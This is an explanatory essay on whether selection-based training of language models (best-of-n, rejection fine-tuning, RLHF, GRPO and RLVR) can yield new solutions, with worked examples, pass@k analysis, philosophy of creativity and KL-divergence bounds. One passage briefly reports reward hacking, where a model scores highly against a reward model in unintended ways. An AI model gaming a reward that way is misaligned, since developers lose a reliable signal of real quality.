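# Whether selection-based training can produce novel solutions

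## How selection-based training works and what counts as new

Selection-based training is a family of methods for improving a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, following probabilities learned from existing text. The model generates several candidate answers to a problem, and a judge scores them. Developers then either keep the best-scoring candidate or adjust the model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Some judges, called verifiers, apply a rule, such as an answer key or unit tests that check whether a program behaves as specified. Others, called reward models, are trained networks, usually fitted to human preferences. Because the model itself generates the candidates, it is fair to ask whether such training can lead to new solutions or only makes solutions already present in the base model (the model before this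 training) more frequent.

People expect selection-based training to produce novel solutions partly because reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) has produced game strategies that surprised experts. The usual example is AlphaGo's move 37 in Go. The Chinese company DeepSeek extended this expectation to language models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained a model by reinforcement learning without first having it imitate worked solutions, hypothesizing that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and DeepSeek reported that habits such as self-checking emerged during training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that such training draws on patterns already in the base model rather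 than giving it new abilities, because base models overtook their trained versions once both had many attempts at each problem.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) overstates the agreement when it describes the field as having "largely settled" on that conclusion. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, finds evidence on both sides and argues that the question can't be answered without specifying what the base model can already do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise calls the success of reinforcement learning "highly contingent", while *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) holds that training can narrow a model's range at first and widen it if it runs long enough. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it arises because authors measure what is "new" in different ways.

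### Four procedures on one problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems for testing language models. For example, one problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. Eight dozen is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. A model may count only one dozen per batch and answer 3. It may also get 6 by accident, by adding the 4 and the 2 in the question.

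Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. It draws n answers, scores them all with a judge and keeps the highest-scoring one. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 answers per problem. Their judge was a network trained on the model's attempts at other problems, each labelled correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. (They called it a verifier, though work on reasoning now mostly uses that word for a rule.) As they acknowledged, such labels mark an attempt as correct even when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Accuracy began to fall when the judge chose among more than 400 answers.

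Rejection fine-tuning uses the same kind of filter to produce training data. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions for each GSM8K training question and discarded those with a wrong answer or a false calculation. They kept one solution for each distinct list of equations and trained the model on these together with the original worked solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model's test accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. On average, 53 of its 100 solutions per question were correct, but these contained only about five distinct lists. A 33-billion-parameter model averaged 89 correct solutions but fewer than three distinct lists, and its accuracy did not improve. Variety among the accepted solutions seems to have mattered more than their number. When Yuan and colleagues pooled accepted solutions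 from several models, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.3%, but some of its training data then came from other models.

Many tasks have no answer key. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, uses a reward model instead. People rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. For each pair, training minimises −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer), where σ is the logistic function, which converts log odds into a probability. If the full cookie solution scores 2.0 and the one that ends in 3 scores 0.5, the difference of 1.5 means an 82% chance that a person would prefer the full solution. The rankers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training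 data was noisy.

OpenAI then trained the language model on these scores with a policy-gradient method. The model writes answers, and each update raises the probability of those that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. InstructGPT used a version called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which needs an additional network to predict the expected score. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, to limit overoptimisation. Overoptimisation occurs when the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

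*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with the additional network. It draws a group of answers to one question and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge is a verifier that gives 1 for a final answer of 6 and 0 for anything else, and the model writes these eight answers.

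| Answer | Working | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 | 6 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 4 × 2 = 8; 8 ÷ 16 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 4 + 2 | 6 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 5 | 2 × 12 = 24; 24 ÷ 16 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 8 × 12 = 86; 86 ÷ 16 | 5.375 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 4 × 24 = 96 | 96 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 | 5 | 0 | −0.58 |

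The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the update raises the probability of all of answers 1 and 4 and lowers that of the other six answers. Answer 4 reached the number six by accident, but a verifier that checks only the final number gives it the same reward as the sound solution.

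If a share p of the group is correct, the advantage of a correct answer is √((1 − p)/p). Rare successes are therefore reinforced more strongly than common ones, with an advantage of 2.65 if only one of the eight answers is correct. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, a limitation *RePO* (2025) points out. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight has only an 8% chance of containing a correct answer. The chance is 15% with the groups of 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* and 47% with the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. At a success rate of one in a million, no group of realistic size is likely to contain a correct answer, and without one the problem contributes nothing to the update.

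Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is policy-gradient training against a verifier. Released models are seldom trained with RLVR alone. DeepSeek-R1 went through RLVR, then fine-tuning partly on its own filtered samples, then another round of reinforcement learning that added reward models for helpfulness and safety. Results from such a model can't automatically be attributed to any one of these steps.

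### What a model can reach

Pass@k is the usual measure of which problems a model can solve. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is about 63% for k = 100 and over 99.99% for k = 1,000.

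In practice p, the chance that a single answer is correct, is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew 200 answers per problem and calculated the chance that a random subset of k would include a correct one. Two correct answers in 200 give an estimate of 75% at k = 100. Putting the observed 1% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 63%, and this method underestimates the chance on average.

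Best-of-n depends on whether a correct answer is among the candidates and whether the judge picks it. Pass@k depends only on the first, which is why Yue and colleagues prefer it as a measure of what a model can solve. One model that Chen and colleagues tested wrote a working program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems, but it solved only 44.5% when they submitted just the attempt to which it had given the highest average probability.

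The measure has weaknesses. It depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. A large k also lets in lucky answers like the 4 + 2 one, so Yue and colleagues read a sample of the mathematical solutions by hand. They also note that with an astronomically large k, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution.

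A language model ordinarily gives every token some probability at every step. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has a nonzero chance of appearing. In this strict sense, the base model can already produce any solution, so training could never add one. The useful notion is effective support, meaning the solutions that a model produces often enough to turn up within a stated number of samples. Wu and colleagues count a question as part of a model's empirical support if at least one of n samples is a verified success. A question's absence from that set is weak evidence about very small probabilities, since a thousand failures in a row are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

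Training sharpens a model when it makes solutions already in the base model's effective support more frequent, and expands that support when it adds solutions that were outside it. Wu and colleagues compare the base and trained models on each question. They call the result preservation if both models succeed, expansion if only the trained model does, shrinkage if only the base model does, and "out of support" if neither does.

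Whether a change counts as sharpening or expansion depends on how many samples are drawn from each model, so a claim of expansion means little without that number. Suppose training raises the success rate on the cookie problem from 1% to 60%. With 1,000 samples from each model, the base model almost certainly solves the problem at least once, and the change counts as sharpening. With ten samples from each, there is about a 90% chance that all of the base model's attempts fail, so the same change will usually look like expansion.

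### Four senses of "new"

A solution can be new in the sense that its text does not appear in the training data. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 test problems by hand because their models had trained on public code that already contained solutions to many existing problems. If the cookie problem is changed to seven batches of three dozen for 21 people, the worked solution (252 cookies, 12 each) may well appear nowhere on the internet. But a base model that reliably solves the original will very probably solve this version too, so solving it would not extend what the model can do. Almost any long answer is new in this sense, so the test rules out little besides copying.

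A solution can be new in the sense that it was outside the base model's effective support. Suppose a model fails the cookie problem in 10,000 attempts because it never converts dozens into single cookies, then solves it after training. The solution is new for that model, even though GSM8K has been public since 2021 and the solution's text may have been in the training data.

A trained model may also reach an old answer by a new procedure. Suppose 16 people share four batches of 24 items equally, and the base model always calculates the total of 96 first, then divides by 16. A trained model that instead gives one batch to each group of four people and divides 24 by 4 has found a new procedure, even though the answer, 6, was already in the base model's effective support. A pass@k comparison that checks only final answers cannot detect this.

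It is hard to decide when two procedures differ. Yuan and colleagues treated 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as distinct, which suited their purpose, but the second would not normally count as a discovery. Qu uses a coarser division, between the skills a model can carry out one at a time and their combination in a complete solution. A model might reliably convert dozens and divide, yet never do one after the other. Whether the combination is new or a rearrangement of old parts depends on the definition of "new", and so does a fair amount of the argument about "novel reasoning". DeepSeek's claim about self-checking also concerns procedure. Part of its evidence is a sudden rise in the word "wait" during training, which shows that a behaviour became more frequent but not whether the base model lacked it.

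A result can also be new in the sense that nobody knew it before. The product of two random 30-digit numbers is almost certainly a number that no person has ever written down, and long multiplication finds it. In a more serious case, someone might sample a base model 10,000 times on an open mathematical problem and use a proof checker, a program that verifies each step, to pick out a valid proof. That proof would be new to mathematics, but it would lie within the base model's effective support at that budget because the base model generated it. Selection could therefore produce a discovery without expanding the model's effective support, so evidence that training only sharpens a model does not settle whether training can lead to results that nobody had.

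### Undirected generation and a fixed judge

People often reason about selection by assuming that candidates arise without any information about what the judge will favour, and that the judge does not change. Both assumptions hold exactly for best-of-n sampling from a fixed model with a fixed judge. All 100 cookie answers come from the same distribution, and the verdict on one has no effect on the next. Rejection fine-tuning as Yuan and colleagues practised it also samples from an unchanged model, but the verdicts then determine what the model is trained on, and any second round of sampling would start from the trained model.

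Policy-gradient training no longer fits the assumption after its first effective update. The eight answers within a group are independent, but earlier rewards have changed the model that writes the next group. If early updates increase the success rate on the cookie problem from 1% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight contains a correct answer rises from 8% to 34%. Rewards on other problems about dozens may also increase the success rate on the cookie problem before the model has ever solved it.

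*DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that it matters whether training samples come from the initial model or the current one. It compared rejection fine-tuning on each. The two did about equally well early in training, when the current model still resembled the initial one, but later the version using fresh samples did clearly better. Training only partly directs the sampling, though. An outcome verifier gives the model a number for each answer without showing where the reasoning failed, and within a group the model still samples at random from its current distribution.

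The penalty for moving away from the starting point does not reliably keep later candidates close to the base model either. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of GRPO omit this penalty. DeepSeek kept it at a small weight but replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps in a 10,400-step run.

An answer key stays the same throughout training, but a reward model can be retrained. The InstructGPT procedure allows developers to collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers and train a new reward model on them, although most of OpenAI's comparisons came from models at an earlier stage. *DeepSeekMath* also tested retraining its reward model between rounds. DeepSeek later kept reward models out of its reasoning training because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in ways the designers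 did not intend. Rules are harder to exploit, but a fixed rule can still be inaccurate, as with the answer key to the cookie problem, which accepts 4 + 2 = 6 every time.

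## The argument over whether selection can create

Psychologists were arguing about undirected generation long before language models existed. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell published "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes", which proposed that people arrive at new ideas by producing variants blindly and keeping the ones that work. A variant is blind in his sense if it does not arise because it will succeed, but it need not be random. Someone who opens a three-digit lock by trying 000, 001, 002 and so on is not guessing at random, but the order carries no information about which number is right. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) explains that Campbell chose "blind" to distinguish this category from the narrower one of random variation.

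Campbell never defined "blind" precisely. Dean Simonton, the psychologist who has done most to develop the theory, writes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) that Campbell offered examples and a few criteria, and later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified". The later word allows for hunches, since a mathematician may strongly suspect that an approach will work but lack the grounds to know it before trying.

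*Universal Selection Theory* quotes Campbell as calling the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", and raises the worry that this may be true by definition. If an increase in knowledge is genuine only when it goes beyond what someone already knew, then the guess that led to it must have been partly blind, and no experiment could refute the theory. But experiments can measure how much of a success came from information the generator already had and how much came from the judge's verdicts.

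### What imitation lacks

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, applied Campbell's scheme to current AI in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk he recorded in 2026. He says discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. A model trained only to imitate examples has variation, because its sampling is partly random. But it can't evaluate what it generates, so it can't keep the good results. A person who asks an image generator for several pictures and picks the best supplies the evaluation. Sutton is more interested in cases where evaluation comes from a clear objective available to the system, such as checkmate or a valid proof. His examples of real discovery include AlphaGo and the theorem prover AlphaProof.

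Two of Sutton's claims are hard to reconcile. He says an imitative model's output can be novel or good but never both, since each choice comes either from chance or from the data. He also says novelty "flickers into existence" and disappears if its value goes unrecognised. But if something valuable disappeared, the model must have produced output that was both novel and good.

The point about unrecognised value is the sounder of the two. For about a third of Chen and colleagues' programming problems, the model wrote a working program within 100 attempts, and running the tests identified that program when the model's own probabilities did not.

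By Sutton's standard, best-of-n sampling counts as discovery, even though it leaves the model unchanged. The model generates varied answers, a judge evaluates them, and the developer keeps the best one. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning draws on patterns already in the base model. Sutton's view is compatible with this conclusion because it concerns what a model and a judge can find together, rather than what training adds to the model.

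Sutton lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among the systems capable of discovery. But AlphaFold learned chiefly from examples of protein shapes that laboratories had already measured. If its predictions for other proteins count as both new and good, then generalising from examples can sometimes do what Sutton says it can't.

A stronger case against Sutton would be a model trained only by imitation that gave one unchecked answer per problem and regularly produced correct results absent from its training data. The model's training data would have to be fully known, because Sutton concedes that nobody can tell how close a model's output is to its sources when they include most of the internet. His positive claim also has a limited range so far. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* points out that his criticism does not apply to language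 models with verifiers or reinforcement learning, but how far such systems can go beyond games, programming and other easily tested tasks remains open.

### Whether reinforcement learning counts as selection

*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses Campbell's theory to argue that RLVR is a genuine process of selection. It also uses the theory to argue that the resulting knowledge belongs to the trained system, not to the people who wrote the text the model first learned from. Someone could accept the first claim and still reject the second.

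In *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity*, Gabora and Kauffman (2016), who are critics of Campbell's theory, set a demanding standard for what counts as selection. They say that selection in Darwin's sense changes the share of each type in a population over generations. In their example, a person has 30 ideas, ten each of types A, B and C. After one round of testing there are 15 of type A, 5 of B and 10 of C, and after several rounds only type A remains. They know of no evidence that people think this way. Someone with three ideas normally just picks the best.

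Best-of-n resembles picking the best of three ideas, while policy-gradient training looks much more like the example with 30. If two of eight answers to the cookie question are correct in one group, later groups may contain five correct answers and eventually eight.

A fixed answer key also judges every candidate by the same criteria, which human work often does not. The key to the cookie problem accepts 6 in every group, from the first to the last. Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, argues that selection requires this consistency, whereas each sketch Picasso made for his painting *Guernica* could change how he judged the next.

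The resemblance to biology is weaker in inheritance. Darwin had to explain how species accumulate change even though parents don't pass on what they acquire during their lives, such as tattoos or a knowledge of chess. A policy-gradient update changes the generator directly, so whatever the generator acquires from one group of answers carries over to the next, and Gabora and Kauffman would not call that natural selection.

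Others disagree about what selection acts on. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a single training run as development, like the growth of one organism, and reserves selection for whole models that developers copy, modify or abandon. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro, 2026) describes the training of language models in general as evolution. That seems to include imitation, which Sutton excludes.

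Little of this affects whether RLVR can find new solutions. As *The trial-and-error method* argues, the success of evolutionary theory shows that blind variation is sufficient for evolution, but not that it is necessary. Guided trials followed by the elimination of failures would also work. RLVR is selection in this broad sense if the judge's verdicts cause the improvement. Researchers can test this by shuffling the verdicts so that correct answers receive no more reward on average than wrong ones. If a model improved just as much with shuffled verdicts, selection for correctness would not explain the improvement.

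### When the guesses are already good

Gabora's main objection is that selection explains less when the candidates are already likely to be good. Dark moths become common on dark trees because predators miss them, and selection explains this only because mutation doesn't favour dark moths where trees are dark. If it did, the bias in mutation would explain most of the change. Gabora argues that human ideas are biased in this way, because expertise and strategy lead people to produce a few ideas that are likely to be good. Gabora and Kauffman conclude that "the variation phase has already done the work" in the limiting case where the generator anticipates the judge perfectly.

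In 2007 Simonton protested that no Darwinian theory requires random selection, and Gabora answered that such theories require random variation. By 2022 he had conceded that he was wrong to call Campbell's theory Darwinian and to equate "blind" with "random". Gabora had already argued in *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity* (2010) that dropping Darwin's name would not help, because a theory of variation and selection is still unnecessary where the generator favours good ideas.

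His more substantial reply is that critics call creative ideas "sighted" without defining the term, and that sight comes in degrees. He describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: p, the initial probability of producing it; u, its eventual usefulness; and v, how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. Then

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = p × u × v

An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 has a creativity of about 0.41 and a sightedness of 0.045. A perfectly sighted idea, with p, u and v all equal to 1, has a creativity of 0.

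Simonton intends these numbers to describe one person's thinking, but they can also describe the cookie problem. Suppose the base model writes the correct solution 1% of the time (p = 0.01), the verifier accepts it (u = 1), and nothing in the model predicts this beforehand (v = 0). The solution's creativity is then 0.99. If training raises p to 0.6 and the model's confidence now predicts acceptance fairly well (v = 0.9), creativity falls to 0.04, so by this definition training makes the solution less creative by making it reliable.

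The accidental answer 4 + 2 = 6 would also score 0.99 if it were equally rare and unforeseen, because the verifier accepts it too, so the formula is only as good as its measure of usefulness. The formula also doesn't answer Gabora's question of what causes good ideas to appear. Simonton presents blind variation as a corollary of his definition of creativity, so the link between them holds whatever the evidence.

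A rough calculation shows how strong the objection is for a pretrained language model. Suppose a correct cookie solution takes 50 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000. Choosing tokens at random would produce one particular solution with a probability of about 1 in 2^780. Many wordings would work, so suppose a trillion, or about 2^40, are correct. The chance of producing any of them is still only 1 in 2^740, so narrowing the possible texts to the correct ones means halving them 740 times. If the base model succeeds once in 100 attempts, pretraining accounts for about 733 of those halvings and the judge's selections account for the other seven.

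By this measure, Gabora is right that most of the work happens in generating candidates, but the result can still be new. If a base model writes a valid proof of an open problem once in 10,000 attempts, the proof checker halves the pool of candidates only about 13 times, but without it nobody could tell the proof from the 9,999 failures. In a related point, Sutton says that variation is always partly informed and partly blind, and that the blind part corresponds to the discovery.

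Defenders of Campbell can also argue that the generator's good guesses came from earlier selection. *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues that informed guesses rest on earlier trial and error, whose successes people remembered. Human writing has been through a great deal of this filtering, since people tend to keep only the proofs that work. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states mathematically that a model which learns to predict filtered text reproduces the filtered probabilities without having to repeat the filtering. This preserves Campbell's general claim, but it places most of the selection in human history and little of it in RLVR.

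RLVR's share of the credit can grow during training, because each update builds earlier verdicts into the generator. Raising a success rate from 1% to 60% takes about six doublings. Raising it from one in a million to 60% takes about 19, and a base model that starts at one in a million would be very unlikely to solve the problem in 1,000 attempts.

Language models allow a better test than artists do. Simonton had people arrange 79 figures from Picasso's *Guernica* sketches by apparent progress towards the finished painting, and he took the false starts they found as a sign of blindness. Gabora replied that Darwin's theory doesn't predict false starts, and that sketches show only a fraction of a painter's thoughts. With a language model, researchers can record every candidate and calculate how probable it was before training. Gabora's objection is stronger if the solutions credited to RLVR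 were already fairly probable in the base model, and weaker if they were extremely improbable and a long series of verdicts made them common.

### Whose knowledge it is

*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* supports its claim that the knowledge belongs to the system by citing recent results such as GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions to several Erdős problems, open questions collected from the work of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. However, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which presents a selection of the harder problems as a test for AI, reports that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Although these solutions were new to mathematics, much of the knowledge in them already existed.

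A released model's success also doesn't show which stage of its training made the solution possible. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) objects to the habit of treating imitation of worked examples as mere copying and reinforcement learning as discovery. Crediting RLVR with a particular solution would require comparing the released model with the same model before RLVR.

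David Deutsch, a physicist who writes on the philosophy of knowledge, raises a more general doubt in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In artificial evolution, programs vary and a fitness function written by a programmer scores them. If a good program emerges, the knowledge in it may have come from the programmer. The same doubt applies to selection-based training, because a judge serves as the fitness function.

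How serious Deutsch's doubt is depends on what the judge contains. The answer key to the cookie problem contains the number 6, so training against it could never reveal an answer its author lacked, though it might lead to a method the author hadn't thought of. Unit tests specify what a program should do without containing the program. A proof checker contains the rules of logic, and its programmers needn't know how to prove the theorems people later submit to it. If a checker helps to find proofs of many theorems its programmers couldn't prove, the programmers are not a plausible source of those proofs. Deutsch's doubt would be much stronger if training stopped succeeding once designers no longer rewarded intermediate steps they had worked out themselves.

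People still choose which problems the model trains on. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) compare today's large-scale post-training, including reinforcement learning, to the older practice of fine-tuning a pretrained model. They argue that this post-training explicitly tailors the model. If so, the people who did the tailoring would deserve part of the credit for the results.

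Nivi's talk *Are LLMs Creative?*, which draws on Deutsch, goes further and attributes all the creativity to the people who supply the training data, program, feedback and prompt. Nivi first argues that a model's output is already implicit in its weights, since the same prompt, settings and random seed always give the same text. But an output can be implicit and still be new. For example, the product of two 30-digit numbers is implicit in those numbers, but it may never have been calculated before.

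Nivi allows one possible exception, in which a true random number generator varies the model's output and the environment determines what counts as knowledge. RLVR with a proof checker comes fairly close to that. If a person evaluates the output, Nivi suspects that the person is making the conjecture, but a referee doesn't become the author of a proof by approving it.

### Changing the criteria

The judge used for selection determines what counts as an answer, even if it contains no part of the answer itself. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished creativity that explores existing rules, creativity that combines ideas from different areas, and creativity that transforms the rules themselves. Perone applies this distinction to automated systems that propose and test hypotheses in *Where the wild Discovery Loops are*. He thinks these systems are getting better at exploring and combining,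 but finds it unclear whether they can change their assumptions or the criteria that define a discovery.

Deutsch makes a similar complaint about learning from reward in *Creative blocks*, an essay on artificial general intelligence. He rejects the idea that a mind's values are whatever experience has reinforced. He thinks that model suits most programming but is "hopeless" for a general intelligence, whose values include the moral and aesthetic ideas that guide its choices. One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that creativity has to use some form of search. That may be right, but a search needs a criterion, and Deutsch's complaint is about where that criterion comes from.

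*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) illustrates the limit with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone and beat an earlier AlphaGo in all 100 games they played. Such a system can improve without human examples, but it doesn't change its own test. People supplied the rules of Go, just as they supply the statements of theorems and decide which are worth proving.

The limit is real but easy to overstate, because a fixed test can reward a change of framework. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had a formula for solving cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4, it gave the ordinary answer 4, but only by using square roots of negative numbers, which most of them thought meaningless. Anyone could check that 4 satisfies the equation, and that check never changed, but the search for ordinary answers helped bring a new kind of number into mathematics.

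A fixed judge can't reward a good answer to a different question. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. The valuable outcome came in the nineteenth century, when mathematicians discovered geometries in which the postulate fails. A judge that rewarded only proofs of the postulate would have given that work a score of zero.

A system could propose its own tests, but some rule has to determine which ones to keep. If that rule is fixed, it imposes the same limit, though the limit may matter less at this level. Natural selection always favours whatever reproduces, yet what it takes to reproduce changes as other organisms change. Novelty search, which rewards behaviour for differing from earlier behaviour, also follows a fixed rule, but what counts as different changes as the search produces new behaviour.

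Solving hard problems would not settle this dispute, because a system could solve every problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* without having posed one. Better evidence against the limit would be a system trained with a fixed judge that came up with a problem, definition or standard for which the judge gave no credit, but which specialists then adopted on its merits. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* conjectures, on the contrary, that a research community made up only of machines would keep solving problems within its tests but run out of new tests.

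## What selection can reach in theory

If the judge gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to everything else, any remaining limit comes from the generator and from how selection changes it. Simple algebra gives the exact limits for best-of-n sampling, but the limits for training depend heavily on whether training on one problem changes how the model responds to another.

### Best-of-n

With an infallible judge, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one of the n candidates is correct. Selection therefore raises the success rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the pass@k formula with k = n. When p is very small, this is close to n × p, so with 64 candidates, a success rate of one in a million becomes about 64 in a million.

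Best-of-n can make any single answer at most n times as likely. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n candidates. If each draw produces the answer with probability q, the chance that at least one draw produces it is at most n × q. This limit holds no matter how the judge chooses among the candidates. To return one particular proof half the time when its base probability is one in a million, a developer would need at least 500,000 candidates.

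A third limit is on how far the model's output distribution as a whole can move, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over answers drawn from the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which corresponds to about 1.44 doublings of probability. Best-of-n multiplies no answer's probability by more than n, so its divergence from the base model can't exceed ln n.

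A slightly longer argument gives a tighter bound. Rank the base model's answers from worst to best, so that a single draw lands at a random position u between 0 and 1. The chance that all n draws land below u is u^n, so the best draw has density n × u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw. The divergence between the two is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u over the position of the best draw. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

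KL divergence ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 64, the bound is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. It is an upper bound because many positions can correspond to the same answer, and merging them can only reduce the divergence.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although earlier papers commonly gave it as the exact value. The paper's counterexample is a model that gives two answers with equal probability. Always choosing the better answer doubles its probability from 1/2 to 1, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

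The gap can also be large for a pass/fail verifier. If the base model solves the cookie problem 1% of the time, best-of-64 solves it 47% of the time, and the exact divergence is about 1.5 nats. Unlimited sampling would raise the divergence only to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is the divergence that results from discarding the 99% of answers that are wrong.

A model trained to imitate best-of-64 perfectly would have the same limits, but only for one round. If developers then drew 64 candidates from the new model and trained on the best, an answer could become up to 4,096 times as likely as in the original model, and after three rounds up to about 262,000 times. These gains compound only if the candidates include a correct answer for the judge to select. At a success rate of one in a million, the first 64 candidates have only a 0.006% chance of including one.

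### Training with a penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, usually over many small updates, so the limit of n no longer applies. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, however, theory does give the best distribution it could reach. In the standard version, training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum, which Beirami and colleagues quote from earlier work, is

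trained probability = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any distribution the model could have, the quantity being maximised equals β ln Z minus β times that distribution's divergence from the one in the formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so only the distribution in the formula maximises the quantity.

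With a verifier that gives 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If β is 0.2, that factor is about 148, and a success rate of 1% rises to 60%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.05, even a solution that starts with a probability of one in a million would end up above 99%.

An answer with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero, since zero times any finite number is zero. Giving it a positive probability would also make the KL divergence infinite, which no finite reward could offset. In this strict sense, penalised training can only redistribute probability among answers the base model could already give.

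Wu and colleagues derive two more consequences for a pass/fail reward. The probabilities of all correct answers to a question rise by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. If the base model finds the total number of cookies first in nine out of ten correct solutions, the ideal trained model does too. The success rate on each question also can't fall, so pass@k can't fall for any k. But Wu and colleagues find that real trained models lose more solutions than they gain, so the losses must come from something the derivation leaves out. The derivation assumes that the model can change its answers to one question without affecting its answers to any other.

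The theorem about zeros rules out almost nothing of practical interest, because a language model ordinarily gives every permitted text a probability above zero. Developers sometimes exclude the least likely tokens during sampling, which creates exact zeros, but changing the sampling settings removes them. The theorem even allows expansion in the sense that matters here, because multiplying a tiny probability by a large factor can bring a solution into effective support.

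### When no candidate succeeds

The formula describes the end point of training, but training may not reach it. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, and on a hard problem almost every group contains only wrong answers.

If p = 0.0001 and the model writes answers in groups of eight, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.9999^8, or about 99.92%. The model needs 1,250 groups on average to produce one correct answer. If training returns to the problem ten times, the chance of getting any correct answer is 0.8%. Yet under the formula with β = 0.05, the ideal model's success rate on this problem is above 99.99%.

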